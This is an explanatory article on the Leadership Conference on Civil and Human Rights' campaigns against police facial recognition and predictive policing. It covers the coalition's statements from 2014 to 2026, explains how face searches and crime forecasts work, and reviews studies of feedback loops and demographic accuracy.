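# The Leadership Conference on facial recognition and police surveillance technology

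## The coalition and the two technologies

The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights is a US coalition of more than 240 national organizations that lobbies Congress and federal agencies on civil rights. Since 2016 it has campaigned against two kinds of police software. Facial recognition compares a face in one image with stored faces to suggest or confirm who the person is. Predictive policing uses past data to forecast where crime will happen, or who will take part in it or be a victim. The coalition regards both as threats to the civil rights of Black and brown communities.

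A. Philip Randolph, the head of the Brotherhood of Sleeping Car Porters, founded the coalition in 1950 with Roy Wilkins of the NAACP and Arnold Aronson of the National Jewish Community Relations Advisory Council. It focused on legislation from the start. *Strength in Coalition*, the Leadership Conference's account of its own history, lists the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the Voting Rights Act of 1965 and the Fair Housing Act of 1968 among the laws it lobbied for and won. Martin Luther King Jr. gave it similar credit at the time, in a telegram he sent after the House passed the 1964 bill. The coalition took its present name in 2010.

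The coalition had more than 220 members in July 2021, according to *Statement of Bertram Lee, Counsel for Media and Technology* (2021), his testimony for the coalition to a House subcommittee on crime. The Leadership Conference's *About Us* gives a figure of more than 240. To join, an organization must be national in scope, share the coalition's values and run a continuing civil rights program, according to the Leadership Conference's *The Coalition*. Members include AARP, the sorority Alpha Kappa Alpha and the digital rights group Access Now, so technology is the main focus of some and a side issue for many others.

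In September 2023 the coalition created a dedicated office for the subject, the Center for Civil Rights and Technology (the Center). The Leadership Conference Education Fund (2023), the coalition's research and education arm, announced it as a hub for advocacy, public education and meetings between civil rights groups, scholars and companies. Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, joined as a senior advisor. An advisory council followed in April 2024. Its members included Lisa Rice of the National Fair Housing Alliance, John C. Yang of Asian Americans Advancing Justice and academics from six institutions (Axios, 2024).

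Maya Wiley is president and chief executive of the Leadership Conference, and Alejandra Montoya-Boyer runs the Center as its vice president. The Leadership Conference's *All Eyes on Tech* (2026), the program for the Center's May 2026 convening, lists both in those posts. K.J. Bagchi held Montoya-Boyer's post in November 2023, according to the coalition's *The Leadership Conference Announces New and Expanded Executive Staff* (2023).

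The Center works on much more than policing. The Leadership Conference's *Center for Civil Rights and Technology* page lists its areas of work as AI and privacy, industry accountability, and broadband access. None of the publications listed there, which run to April 2026, has facial recognition or predictive policing in its title. The closest are letters on government surveillance. Most of the coalition's work on the two police technologies predates the Center.

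### Four ways to take a position

The coalition states its views publicly through testimony, joint statements, letters and endorsements of bills. These differ in whose names are attached to them.

When a staff member testifies, the position is the coalition's own. In 2021, Lee asked Congress for a ban on police use of facial recognition or a moratorium, meaning a halt that lasts until a stated condition is met, such as a new act of Congress. He introduced the Leadership Conference with its standard phrase about being "charged by its diverse membership," but he was not speaking for each of its 220 member organizations. Members don't have to agree with every position, and those that disagree can keep quiet or argue the opposite under their own names. The Leadership Conference's *Task Forces* explains that eleven task forces of members, including one on justice reform and one on media and telecommunications,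 draw up legislative priorities for each new Congress. Interested members can thus influence the coalition's work without committing every member to the result.

Lee told the subcommittee that 40 advocacy organizations had signed the June 2021 joint statement on facial recognition. Even if all 40 belonged to the coalition, they would make up less than a fifth of its members. It is hard to tell why the other members did not sign, since an organization may stay off a statement because it disagrees, has no staff for the subject, or did not respond in time.

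Letters usually make a particular request, often timed to a hearing or a vote. The opening line shows whom a letter represents. In June 2020, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2020) wrote to congressional leaders about policing expressly on its own behalf. Its *Civil Rights November Letter to Senate Commerce Committee Leadership* (2026), about a nomination to the Federal Communications Commission, instead begins "On behalf of the undersigned civil rights groups," which commits only the groups that signed it. Members sign individually. For example, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law separately announced that it had joined a February 2026 Leadership Conference letter on surveillance by the Department of Homeland Security.

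The coalition sometimes acts jointly with other groups. On December 1, 2026, it and seven other organizations, including the NAACP and the National Urban League, sent the incoming Democratic leaders of Congress a civil rights agenda. Dee Dee Henderson reported in *Civil Rights Agenda* (2026) that the eight groups asked for hearings on discriminatory policing and for AI rules with independent audits and a right to sue. The algorithmic decisions she lists from the letter concern housing, jobs, loans, prices and health care.

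InfluenceWatch, a critical guide to advocacy groups, describes such letters as the coalition's main activity and says most of the signers are already members. If so, a long list of signatures is decent evidence of which members cared enough to sign, but not of support from outside the coalition.

An endorsement is an organization's declared support for a named bill, usually recorded in the sponsors' press release. Unlike a general call for a moratorium, it ties the organization to a specific text, though Congress may amend that text afterward. The endorsed bill may not be what the organization wants most. A group that would prefer a ban can endorse a bill that only regulates because it thinks the bill is better than current law. As with testimony, when the coalition endorses a bill, that does not mean that its members do too.

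### How a facial recognition search works

A police search starts with a picture of someone the police cannot name, perhaps a frame from a shop's security camera or a photo from social media. The software finds the face, adjusts it to a standard position and size, and passes it through a neural network. The network produces a list of numbers, often several hundred, called a template. Developers train the network on many photographs of people whose identities they know, until it tends to produce similar templates for photographs of the same person and dissimilar ones for different people.

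The other half of the search is the face database: the stored photographs, such as mugshots or driver's license pictures, that the software searches. It holds a template for each photograph, compares the new template with all of them, and gives each pair a similarity score. One common score treats the two templates, a and b, as arrows in a space of several hundred dimensions and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

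s = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The score is 1 when the arrows point the same way and falls as they diverge. It measures how similar the two faces are as the network represents them. It is not the probability that the photographs show the same person, although an officer who sees "97 percent" on a screen could easily mistake it for that.

The software then ranks the stored photographs by score and returns the top of the list as candidates. An agency can set a confidence threshold, a minimum score below which no candidate appears, or ask for a fixed number of candidates, say the best 50, however weak their scores. If the wanted person is not in the face database, a search with a strict threshold may correctly return no one, but a search for the best 50 will return 50 wrong people.

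An officer or a trained examiner then compares the candidates with the original picture and picks one, or none. The pick is supposed to be a lead that police check against other evidence, such as an alibi or phone records. Showing the candidate's photograph to a witness is a weaker check than it looks, because the software chose that person for resembling the one in the picture.

A false match, or false positive, pairs images of two different people. A false non-match, or false negative, fails to pair two images of the same person. Raising the threshold produces fewer false matches but more false non-matches. In police work, the two errors harm different people, since a false non-match may leave a crime unsolved, while a false match can lead officers to investigate someone who had nothing to do with it.

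The number of false matches depends as much on the size of the face database as on the quality of the software. If the software wrongly matches two different people with probability p, a search of N photographs of other people will produce about N × p false matches. Lee put the FBI's own face database at more than 30 million photographs. Even if the software wrongly matched only one pair of strangers in a million, a search of 30 million photographs would produce about 30 false matches.

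That arithmetic separates a police search from one-to-one verification, such as unlocking a phone or passing through a passport gate. In verification, the software makes a single comparison, between the person at the camera and the identity that person claims. The photograph is usually good, and the user wants the system to work. With the same one-in-a-million error rate, an impostor would almost never get through. A vendor can accurately quote that rate for a phone, but it gives little indication of how well the software would search millions of mugshots for a match to a blurred video frame.

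Live scanning compares every face that passes a camera with a watchlist, whereas a search of stored photographs begins with one image from an investigation. The software raises an alert when a score clears the threshold. If 10,000 people walk past and the watchlist has 1,000 names, the software makes 10 million comparisons, and the same error rate yields about ten false alerts. In 2016, body cameras could not yet do the live scanning that worried civil rights groups. Scientific American's *Police Body Camera Use* explained that they lacked the processing power and battery life to recognize people on the spot, though police could already run recognition on stored footage.

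### Two kinds of predictive policing

Facial recognition is meant to identify a person in an existing image. Predictive policing concerns future events and comes in two forms.

Place-based systems forecast where crime will occur, mostly from past crime reports. PredPol, one of the best-known products, used the type, location and time of each incident to estimate where similar crimes were most likely to happen next. Officers starting a shift received a map marked with boxes, about 500 feet on a side, to patrol when they had time.

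Person-based systems forecast who will commit or suffer violence. They use records about individuals, such as arrests, age and past gunshot injuries, and some add a person's links to other people in police files. Officers get a list of names or a score for each person. Chicago's police ran one such program, the Strategic Subject List, which scored people on a scale up to 500. Officers visited some people with high scores at home to warn them and offer services. A score can draw police attention to one person anywhere in the city, whereas a place-based forecast draws it to anyone in the marked area.

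Neither output is evidence that someone committed a crime. Both depend on police records, which show what victims reported and what officers went looking for but leave out unrecorded crime.

### What the coalition said before 2016

Lee told the subcommittee that the Leadership Conference had spoken out against police use of facial recognition since 2016. The earliest document he cited was an October 2016 letter to the Justice Department. The coalition had addressed the subject before then, in milder terms.

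The coalition first took up data policy in February 2014, when it and 13 other organizations published *Civil Rights Principles for the Era of Big Data* (2014) during a 90-day White House review of big data. The document names neither technology. According to the Leadership Conference's press release, *Civil and Human Rights Orgs Speak Out for the First Time* (2014), national civil and human rights groups had never before spoken publicly about what big data meant for the communities they represent. The signers called for fairness in automated decisions, warrants and other independent oversight of police, individual control over personal data, a right to correct mistakes in it, and an end to "high-tech profiling." They also asked for clear limits and audits for new surveillance tools, which implies that the tools would stay in use.

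The Obama administration cited the principles in its big data report. The shareholder advocacy group Open MIC noted this in *Civil Rights Leaders Announce Principles to Protect Civil Rights and Technology* (2020), when civil rights leaders issued an updated set. Wade Henderson, then the coalition's president, used equally general language as late as May 2016, when he welcomed another White House report in *Civil and Human Rights Coalition Applauds Big Data and Civil Rights Report* (2016).

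After the police killings and protests of 2014 and 2015, departments were buying body cameras quickly, and many people hoped the footage would hold officers to account. The coalition and its allies saw that police could also search the footage with facial recognition. On May 15, 2015, a group of 34 organizations released a set of principles, according to the Leadership Conference's *Civil Rights, Privacy, and Media Rights Organizations Weigh in* (2015). The technology research group Upturn coordinated the drafting, and its *Civil Rights Principles on Body Worn Cameras* (2015) contains the text. The signers wrote that facial recognition "must be carefully limited." They reasoned that officers wearing cameras would be common in heavily policed neighborhoods and rare elsewhere, so the software would give police a far closer view of some communities than of others.

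This is an argument about disparate impact, which occurs when a practice burdens one group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it. The argument holds even if the software never makes a mistake. Six years later, Lee made a related argument to Congress, that better accuracy would not solve the problem.

In November 2015, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and Upturn published *Police Body Worn Cameras*, a scorecard based on the principles. They graded the camera policies of 25 police departments on eight criteria, such as how long the department kept footage and whether officers could watch it before writing their reports. The eighth criterion was limits on facial recognition and other biometric technology. A department earned the top mark on this criterion if its policy "sharply limits" the use of such technology, even without a ban. Only Baltimore's policy addressed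 biometric technology at all.

The second edition, *Scorecard of 50 Local Police Body Camera Programs Shows Nationwide Failure* (August 2016), reported that five more departments now had limits: Baltimore County, Boston, Cincinnati, Montgomery County in Maryland, and Parker, Colorado. The coalition presented this rise from one department to six as a positive trend. The rise is less impressive than it sounds, because of the five, only Parker had been graded in the first edition, in 2015. The departments were also not a random sample. The first edition included some, possibly Parker among them, because they had promising policies. The scorecard also graded written rules, which officers may not follow.

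A third edition in 2017 extended the exercise to 75 cities. Protection against biometric technology was the most widespread failing, Gizmodo reported.

The coalition's record on police facial recognition begins in May 2015, about 17 months before the letter Lee cited. Lee's date is fair if it marks the start of open opposition. In 2015 the Leadership Conference wanted police departments to write rules for the technology and was willing to give full marks to any that did.

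## The 2016 joint statement on predictive policing

On August 31, 2016, the Leadership Conference and 16 other organizations issued *Predictive Policing Today* (2016), a joint statement about the software that police departments were buying to forecast crime. Free Press, a media advocacy group that signed it, said in Common Dreams' *Sounding the Alarm on Predictive Policing* (2016) that the Leadership Conference had mobilized the others. The signers included the NAACP, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. Most of the rest worked on technology or media policy, so the list is weak evidence of what the coalition's wider membership thought.

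Upturn helped draft the statement and released its own report, *Stuck in a Pattern*, the same day. The report is therefore not independent support for the statement, though much of it relies on public documents that readers could check. Upturn's staff surveyed the 50 largest US police departments and some others that had considered the software. *Predictive Policing Systems*, a companion inventory, explains that they read vendors' marketing, research papers, contracts, news stories and documents that agencies had released under public records laws.

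At least 20 of the 50 departments had used a predictive system, and at least 11 more were looking into one. The true numbers may be higher, since a department can install such software on an analyst's computer without outsiders noticing. Upturn identified ten vendors, according to StateScoop's *As 'predictive policing' data tools spread nationwide*. Most of the systems forecast places, not people. Chicago was the only city where Upturn found a public policy on how police could use the forecasts.

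Upturn knew of only two rigorous US studies of predictive policing by researchers with no stake in the result, both from the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. Neither found that the software made anyone safer. One covered a tool that police in Shreveport, Louisiana, had built, and the other covered Chicago's Strategic Subject List. Upturn acknowledged that several studies by developers of such tools had found benefits.

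### What the signers asked for

The statement has six points, starting with secrecy. The signers complained that vendors had sought gag clauses and had asked departments to spend officers' time resisting public records requests. They wanted police and vendors to disclose what data a system used, how its algorithm worked and what officers would do with the forecasts. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute that had signed the statement, sued New York City's police for records in December 2016 and began to receive them in November 2018. The records showed that the department had tested three vendors' products in 2016 and then built its own, according to the center's *NYPD Predictive Policing Third Party Vendors* (2021).

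The signers also thought the software ignored community needs, because most systems focused only on the rate of reported crime. A department that watches only that number may not notice that its patrols are using more force or losing residents' trust, so the signers wanted police to track every use of coercive authority.

The signatories based their constitutional argument mainly on the Fourth Amendment, under which an officer needs reasonable suspicion about a particular person to make a stop. They argued that a computer's forecast can never add to that suspicion. They also warned that forecasts could erode due process and equal protection.

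The fourth complaint was that police used forecasts to increase enforcement instead of using them to direct job training, health care and other services. Chicago's list was supposed to lead to preventive help. *Predictions Put Into Practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), a RAND evaluation of the 2013 pilot, found that people on the list were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Saunders and colleagues suggested that some officers may have used the list as a source of leads for closing cases. Only three of the 405 people murdered in the program's first year had been on the list, according to an article archived by the AI Incident Database. Chicago police replied that they had since more than doubled the list's accuracy and would offer better services.

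The signers were more positive about predicting police misconduct, and their fifth complaint was that few departments had tried it. The Charlotte-Mecklenburg department in North Carolina had worked with University of Chicago researchers to predict which officers were likely to have a harmful encounter with the public, and offered those officers counseling. Upturn's David Robinson told StateScoop that a mistaken offer of help does far less damage than a mistaken arrest.

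Last, the signers said no one was monitoring the systems' racial impact. They asked for continuing public audits of every system, in use or planned, with results by race and neighborhood, and wanted departments to correct any disparities.

The signatories did not ask for a general ban on predictive policing. They came closest on unexplained "threat" scores for individuals, which they said had no valid place in constitutional policing. For other new systems, they wanted public debate and independent expert assessment before any wide deployment. Wade Henderson, the coalition's president, sounded harsher in The Leadership Conference's *Civil Rights and Tech Advocates Sound Alarm on Racial Bias* (2016), calling the practice "fortune-teller policing."

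Some activists thought this far too mild. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a Los Angeles group that wants to abolish police surveillance, responded to Upturn's report with a letter, *Predictive Policing* (2016). The group accused Upturn of moving to "reform" too soon and of barely consulting the people police were watching, and it demanded an immediate end to all such technology. Its objection applies equally to the joint statement.

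### Police records and the feedback loop

The signers' central argument was that police records mainly document how police respond to the reports they receive and the situations they encounter. Software trained on these records may learn where officers have been and send them back to the same places.

Suppose districts A and B have the same amount of crime, but police have patrolled A more heavily, so A has 60 of the last 100 recorded crimes and B has 40. Suppose also that the records contain only crimes that officers find, and that officers find crime in proportion to patrols. If the department assigns patrols in proportion to the records, A gets 60 percent of the patrols and accounts for 60 of the next 100 records. The false gap persists, and each new batch of records seems to confirm it. If the department instead sends 80 percent of its patrols to the district with more recorded crime,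 A accounts for 80 of the next 100 records, which gives it 140 of the 200 total, or 70 percent.

Reports from victims weaken this loop because victims call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. If half of the 100 new records come from victims, and victims report equally often in both districts, each district gets 25 of those records and only the other 50 depend on patrols.

| How the department assigns patrols | Next 100 records (A–B), officers' finds only | Next 100 records (A–B), half from victims |
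|---|---|---|
| In proportion to past records | 60–40 | 55–45 |
| 80 percent to the top-ranked district | 80–20 | 65–35 |

With proportional patrols, victims' reports gradually erase the false gap between the districts. Under the 80 percent rule, the reports shrink the gap, but new records still split 65 to 35. If people in one district trust the police less and call less often, the reports will be skewed too.

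In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) modeled predictive policing with an urn of red and black balls. Each ball stands for a recorded crime, and its color shows which of two districts the crime was in. A ball is drawn at random, and an officer goes to the district of that color. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that color is added. If the two districts have equal crime rates, the long-run share of red balls is random, but its average is the starting share, so an early imbalance tends to last. If an officer instead finds crime on 10 percent of visits to one district and 11 percent of visits to the other, the second district eventually gets virtually all the patrols.

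Ensign and colleagues then used estimates of drug crime in Oakland, California, to compare the two districts with the most recorded incidents. The true rates would have justified sending 56.7 percent of patrols to the first district. When the model learned only from crimes that officers discovered, that share rose to 100 percent. When residents' reports had equal weight, the researchers' formula gives about 60 percent, which is slightly too high. That result assumes that residents report crime at its true rate, which the researchers considered generous. PredPol's algorithm did worse in their simulations and seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reports from residents.

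They also found a way to correct the forecasts. If officers spend 90 percent of their time in one of two districts, the department discards 90 percent of the crimes they discover there, and 10 percent of those they discover in the other, before updating the forecast. In simulations this brought the forecasts back to roughly the true rates, though it doesn't correct for skewed reporting by residents. A department can do this only if it knows which records came from patrols, so the result supports the signers' demand for disclosure better than it would support a ban.

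### Studies of the software

The best-known evidence for the signers' argument appeared a few weeks after the statement, in Kristian Lum and William Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016). They ran PredPol's published algorithm on Oakland police records of drug crime from 2010 and 2011. For comparison, they used census data and a national health survey to estimate where drug users lived. Estimated drug use was about the same across racial groups, but the software would have led police to target Black people at roughly twice the rate of white people, according to Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*. When Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find extra crime wherever the software sent them, the forecasts became even more concentrated on the same places.

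Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* reported PredPol's reply that it left drug crime out of its forecasts because police can enforce drug laws selectively. Lum answered in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that she and Isaac had chosen drug crime because health surveys offered a measure of it that did not come from the police. She argued that records of other crimes would be biased too, because police attention and residents' willingness to report both vary by neighborhood. That is plausible, but the size of the bias surely depends on the crime. Drug users seldom report themselves, whereas burglary victims often call the police, so the Oakland simulation probably shows the problem near its worst.

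The main evidence on the other side comes from a field experiment in Los Angeles. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three police divisions received daily maps with 20 boxes to patrol. Each day's map was randomly assigned to come from either PredPol's algorithm or a human crime analyst, and the officers did not know which. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), by Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, compared arrests over 510 test days and found no significant difference in the racial makeup of the people arrested (p = 0.70). The algorithm's boxes had about twice as many arrests as the analysts' boxes, but also more crime. Arrests per reported crime were about the same for both in two divisions and lower in the algorithm's boxes in the third, at 8.5 percent against 14.9 percent.

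Two of the three researchers co-founded PredPol. Even so, random assignment makes this a good test of whether the software skews arrests more than a human analyst does, though it can't show whether either is fair. If the analysts were already sending officers to Black and Latino neighborhoods too often, software that did the same would show no added bias. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell whether the arrests themselves were biased, and they had no data on stops and searches. The forecasts covered only burglary, car theft and theft from cars, and the researchers wrote that "pessimism may be warranted" for crimes where officers have more discretion.

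In another 2018 study, less favorable to the company, a team led by a PredPol founder estimated that in Indianapolis the software would have given Latino residents two to four times the patrols of white residents, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times. An adjusted version narrowed the gap but forecast crime less accurately, and PredPol did not adopt it. Its chief executive told The Markup (2021), a news outlet that investigates technology, that the change would have reduced protection for the neighborhoods with the most victims. He has a serious point if those neighborhoods really do have more crime, but police records alone can't establish that. If the records exaggerate the difference, residents get extra police attention for no good reason.

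The Markup and Gizmodo carried out the first independent audit of PredPol's forecasts, after Gizmodo found them unprotected online. They analyzed 5.9 million predictions for 38 US cities and counties from 2018 to 2021. In 20 of the 38, most white residents lived in areas with fewer forecasts than the median, or none. The same was true of Black residents in four places and Latino residents in seven. The audit shows that forecasts can follow race closely even when the software uses no data on race. PredPol had said that leaving out such data avoided civil rights violations. The reporters had no independent measure of crime, so they could not tell how much the racial pattern reflected real differences in crime.

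The feedback argument requires patrols to generate extra records, but The Markup found that in the 11 departments that supplied arrest data, arrest rates in the forecast areas were the same whether or not the software had predicted a crime that day. Officers may have ignored the forecasts, but nearly every department refused to release data on how officers responded. The feedback loop is well established in mathematical models, but none of these studies observed it in a real police department.

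### After 2016

Many early customers gave up PredPol. The forecasts The Markup analyzed stop before 2021 for 20 of the 38 places, including Los Angeles, where they end in April 2020. In January 2024, seven Democratic members of Congress asked the Justice Department to stop funding predictive policing unless it could ensure that the systems would not have a discriminatory impact, as Sankin (2024) reported in *Senators Demand Justice Department Halt Funding to Predictive Policing Programs*. The department had paid for much of the early research. Nancy La Vigne, who directed its research institute, conceded at a workshop that the algorithms had too often led to over-policing, according to the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2024). She added that police would keep using data to direct patrols even without the algorithms.

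Forecasting tools remain in use. ACLU of Colorado's *Law Enforcement in the Age of AI* (2025) described predictive policing programs as commonplace in the state. *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), the proceedings of the National Academies workshop, reported that another speaker expected AI forecasting to become part of ordinary police software. That would make its use harder to count than when vendors sold it as a separate product. The R Street Institute, a think tank more favorable to the tools, argued in *What Works in American Policing Part 6* that they still have promise if police confirm that they work and add safeguards. Those conditions are close to what the signers wanted in 2016.

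The Leadership Conference does not appear to have issued another statement devoted to predictive policing, but in September 2019 its criminal justice platform, *Vision for Justice 2020 and Beyond*, called for a ban on police use of both predictive policing and facial recognition. The platform's overview does not define predictive policing, so it is unclear whether the ban would cover forecasts of officer misconduct, which the 2016 signers had encouraged. AFSCME, a member union that represents public safety officers, noted in the same document that it did not support several of the recommendations, but did not specify which ones.

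In May 2024 comments to the Justice Department, The Leadership Conference (2024) and six other groups cited an updated version of the platform, which called for a moratorium or ban on several criminal justice technologies. The groups listed predictive policing among the uses of AI that affect people's rights. Much as the 2016 signers had, they also asked for impact assessments, independent evaluation and ongoing monitoring of any AI system the department chose to use.

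The Leadership Conference raised the feedback loop again in its July 2026 *Civil Rights Letter to House Democratic AI Commission*, as one example of how AI can discriminate. The coalition and its co-signers asked for independent audits of AI in housing, employment, credit, education, insurance, health care and public benefits, but did not include policing in that list.

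## The case against police facial recognition, 2016 to 2021

On October 18, 2016, seven weeks after the predictive policing statement, the coalition and 51 other organizations wrote about facial recognition to Vanita Gupta, head of the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division. The letter, which the ACLU (2016) published, lists a contact at each of the two groups that organized it, the ACLU and the Leadership Conference.

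The signers asked the division to examine, in its investigations of police departments, whether surveillance technology, including facial recognition, had a disparate impact on communities of color. They also asked it to work with the FBI to examine whether the FBI's own searches had such an impact. Neither request would have stopped any searches, but in the coalition's press release, *50 Advocacy Orgs Urge Justice Department to Investigate Police Use of Face Recognition* (2016), the ACLU's Neema Singh Guliani called for a halt to widespread police use "until meaningful safeguards are in place."

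The letter's main threat was the loss of federal funding. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination in programs that receive federal money, and federal money had paid for some of these systems. The sheriff's office in Pinellas County, Florida, started its program only after winning a Justice Department grant. The signers argued that if facial recognition was contributing to racial disparities, it might violate Title VI, and the government would then have to withdraw the funds.

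Most of the evidence came from *The Perpetual Line-Up*, a report that Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy & Technology released the same day. It found that police could search photographs of more than 117 million American adults, about half the total. Of 52 agencies that reported using the technology, nine required some kind of audit, and only one clearly had a working audit system. This finding supported the signers' request, because the department could not assume that the searches were fair if almost no one was checking them.

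The evidence of racial bias was thinner. The signers had no count of the photographs in the face databases that police searched in Baltimore and Maricopa County, Arizona. They inferred from arrest rates that Black people were overrepresented. They also cited a 2012 study, co-written by an FBI expert, in which several leading algorithms were 5 to 10 percent less accurate on African Americans than on white people. They worried that when software missed the right suspect, it might return an innocent person instead. The study was already dated by 2016 because developers were switching to a newer generation of neural networks.

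### The six concerns

By 2021 the coalition wanted police facial recognition searches to stop. On June 3 it released a joint statement, *Civil Rights Concerns Regarding Law Enforcement Use of Face Recognition Technology* (2021), with Upturn and New America's Open Technology Institute. The published list has 42 signers, two more than Lee told Congress, and includes the Leadership Conference and its Education Fund as separate signers. Lee's July 13 testimony makes the same argument as the statement and repeats much of its wording.

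The signers' first concern was that facial recognition, however accurate it became, would add to the burden on communities that police already target. In San Diego, police had used it on people of color up to 2.5 times as often as would be expected from their share of the population.

The signers' second objection was about privacy. At least 31 states let police search driver's license photographs or request such searches, and several large cities had tried software that scans live video. The signers compared these practices to *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), in which the Supreme Court ruled that police need a warrant to collect more than seven days of a person's phone location records. They said only that it was "arguable" that the same reasoning covers faces.

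The third concern was freedom of speech and assembly. During the 2015 protests over Freddie Gray's death, Baltimore police used facial recognition to find people with outstanding warrants and arrested them in the crowd. Police in Washington, New York and Miami used it to identify protesters in 2020. The signers predicted that fear of facial recognition would keep people away from protests. This is plausible, but they had no measure of how many people would stay away.

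Fourth, the signers argued that secrecy denied defendants due process. Prosecutors must hand over evidence that favors the accused, but police often conceal that they used facial recognition. A defendant who does not know about the search cannot ask whether an officer edited the picture or which other candidates the software returned.

The fifth concern was consent. Clearview AI, whose customers included hundreds of police agencies and companies, had taken more than 3 billion faceprints from photographs on the web without telling the people in them. Drivers had also not agreed to let police search their license photos when the pictures were taken.

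The last of the six concerns was that the software misidentifies Black, Asian and Indigenous people more often. It is the only one that depends on the software being less accurate for some groups than for others.

Both documents place facial recognition in a history of surveillance that begins with slave patrols, which hunted people escaping slavery, and continues through COINTELPRO, the FBI's secret program to monitor and disrupt civil rights groups and other political movements. This history is good evidence that American police have used surveillance against Black political activity, and the Baltimore arrests suggest that the risk is current. It is a weaker argument for banning facial recognition in particular, since it would count against security cameras too. Barry Friedman, a New York University law professor who testified at the same hearing, also cited COINTELPRO, but concluded in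 *Written Testimony of Barry Friedman* (2021) that Congress should regulate facial recognition, not ban it.

The statement and Lee both asked for "a ban or moratorium" without choosing between them, and neither said what would end a moratorium. This is a gap, because if police facial recognition is dangerous at any level of accuracy, as both argued, the logical request is a ban. A moratorium makes more sense for people who think good rules could make the technology acceptable. The loose wording probably made it easier for so many groups to sign.

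### Would better accuracy remove the harm?

Suppose a city has a million residents, and one group makes up 30 percent of them but 60 percent of a face database of 100,000 mugshots. Suppose also that the software has no racial bias and wrongly matches any two strangers with a probability of 1 in 100,000. A search for someone who is not in the database produces one false match on average. In 1,000 such searches, about 600 of the false matches would be to members of the group and 400 to other residents. That is 2 per 1,000 residents inside the group and 0.57 per 1,000 outside it, so members of the group face 3.5 times the risk of a false match.

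If the software produced one-tenth as many false matches, the group would get 60 and everyone else would get 40. Members would still face 3.5 times the risk, but there would be 540 fewer false matches against them. Lee was therefore right that better accuracy would not remove the disparity, but it could still spare many people a false match, provided police set a threshold instead of always asking for a fixed number of candidates.

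The example makes one unrealistic assumption, which is that the software confuses all strangers equally often. In practice it mostly confuses people of similar ancestry, sex and age. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, gives a fuller formula:

false matches = who police search for × how often the software confuses each pair of groups × who is in the database

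Suppose the software confuses people only with others in the same group, and does so at equal rates across groups. If the group makes up a share s of the people police search for, its share of false matches is 0.6s / (0.6s + 0.4(1 − s)).

| Group's share of the people police search for | Its share of false matches if the software confuses all strangers equally | Its share if the software confuses only people in the same group |
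|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 60 percent | 39 percent |
| 50 percent | 60 percent | 60 percent |
| 60 percent | 60 percent | 69 percent |

The group gets more than its 30 percent share of false matches in every case. How much more depends on both whom police search for and whose photographs they hold, so San Diego's figures are as relevant as the mugshot databases.

Friedman proposed that police search photographs of everyone, because mugshot collections reflect decades of discriminatory arrests. In the example, this would cut the group's share of false matches from 60 to 30 percent. But the database would be ten times larger, so at the same threshold 1,000 searches would produce 10,000 false matches, and 3,000 of them would be of people in the group, up from 600. The proposal helps the group only if police also raise the threshold or limit the number of candidates.

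The objection to tracking would hold even if the software never made a mistake. Police could use it to list everyone at a rally or a mosque, and greater accuracy would make the list more useful to them. Robert Williams, whom Detroit police had wrongly arrested after a false match, told the subcommittee that he did not want his daughters' faces in a government database even if the technology became accurate (*Testimony of Robert Williams*, 2021).

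Lee overstated how far tracking had gone when he wrote that the persistent tracking of everyone in public "is now our reality." The joint statement describes only pilot projects in major cities. Lee's example was that Los Angeles police had sought footage of Black Lives Matter protests from Amazon's Ring cameras, but he did not say that anyone had run facial recognition on it. The objection clearly applies to live scanning of crowds, which Friedman also opposed. It has much less force against a single search for a murder suspect, unless one thinks that police who can run such searches will end up scanning crowds.

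### What the accuracy studies measured

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that classify people in photographs as male or female. Some misclassified darker-skinned women nearly 35 percent of the time. Gender classification is a different task from identification, so one program can mistake a woman for a man while another correctly matches two photographs of her.

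The joint statement nevertheless cited *Gender Shades* as evidence that facial recognition is inaccurate. Lee more carefully described the programs as "facial analysis algorithms," but he used the result to support his claim that facial recognition is inherently biased. NIST researchers Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka had already objected to this use of the study in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019). *Gender Shades* is still a fair warning about training data. Microsoft quickly improved its gender classifier by using more balanced photographs, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026), and unbalanced data can also harm facial recognition.

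Grother and colleagues tested 189 facial recognition algorithms from 99 developers on 18 million photographs from government files. False non-match rates usually differed between demographic groups by a factor of less than 3, but false match rates often differed by a factor of 10 to more than 100.

The 100-fold difference comes from one-to-one verification, the task a passport gate performs. The researchers used good-quality photographs from applications for immigration benefits and compared people by country of birth. False matches were most common for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for those born in Eastern Europe. Lee and the joint statement correctly described the figure as a comparison between countries but did not mention that it concerned verification.

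Williams told Congress that facial recognition misidentifies Asian and Black people up to 100 times more often than white people. This is a common way to shorten the finding, and NIST encouraged it by referring to "Asian and African American faces" in its announcement, which HSToday carried. The announcement did specify one-to-one matching.

The results closest to police work came from US mugshots. In verification, American Indians had the highest rates of false matches, and Black and Asian people also had elevated rates. In searches of a database of 1.6 million FBI mugshots, Black women had more false matches, according to *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition Software* (Price, 2019). But several developers, including Idemia and NEC, supplied search algorithms with no detectable difference between groups, and these were among the most accurate. That result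 is hard to reconcile with Lee's claim that the technology is inherently biased.

The mugshot tests also conflicted with the 2012 study the coalition had cited. Black people now had the lowest rate of false non-matches, though the researchers thought this might only reflect how much time had passed between the photographs.

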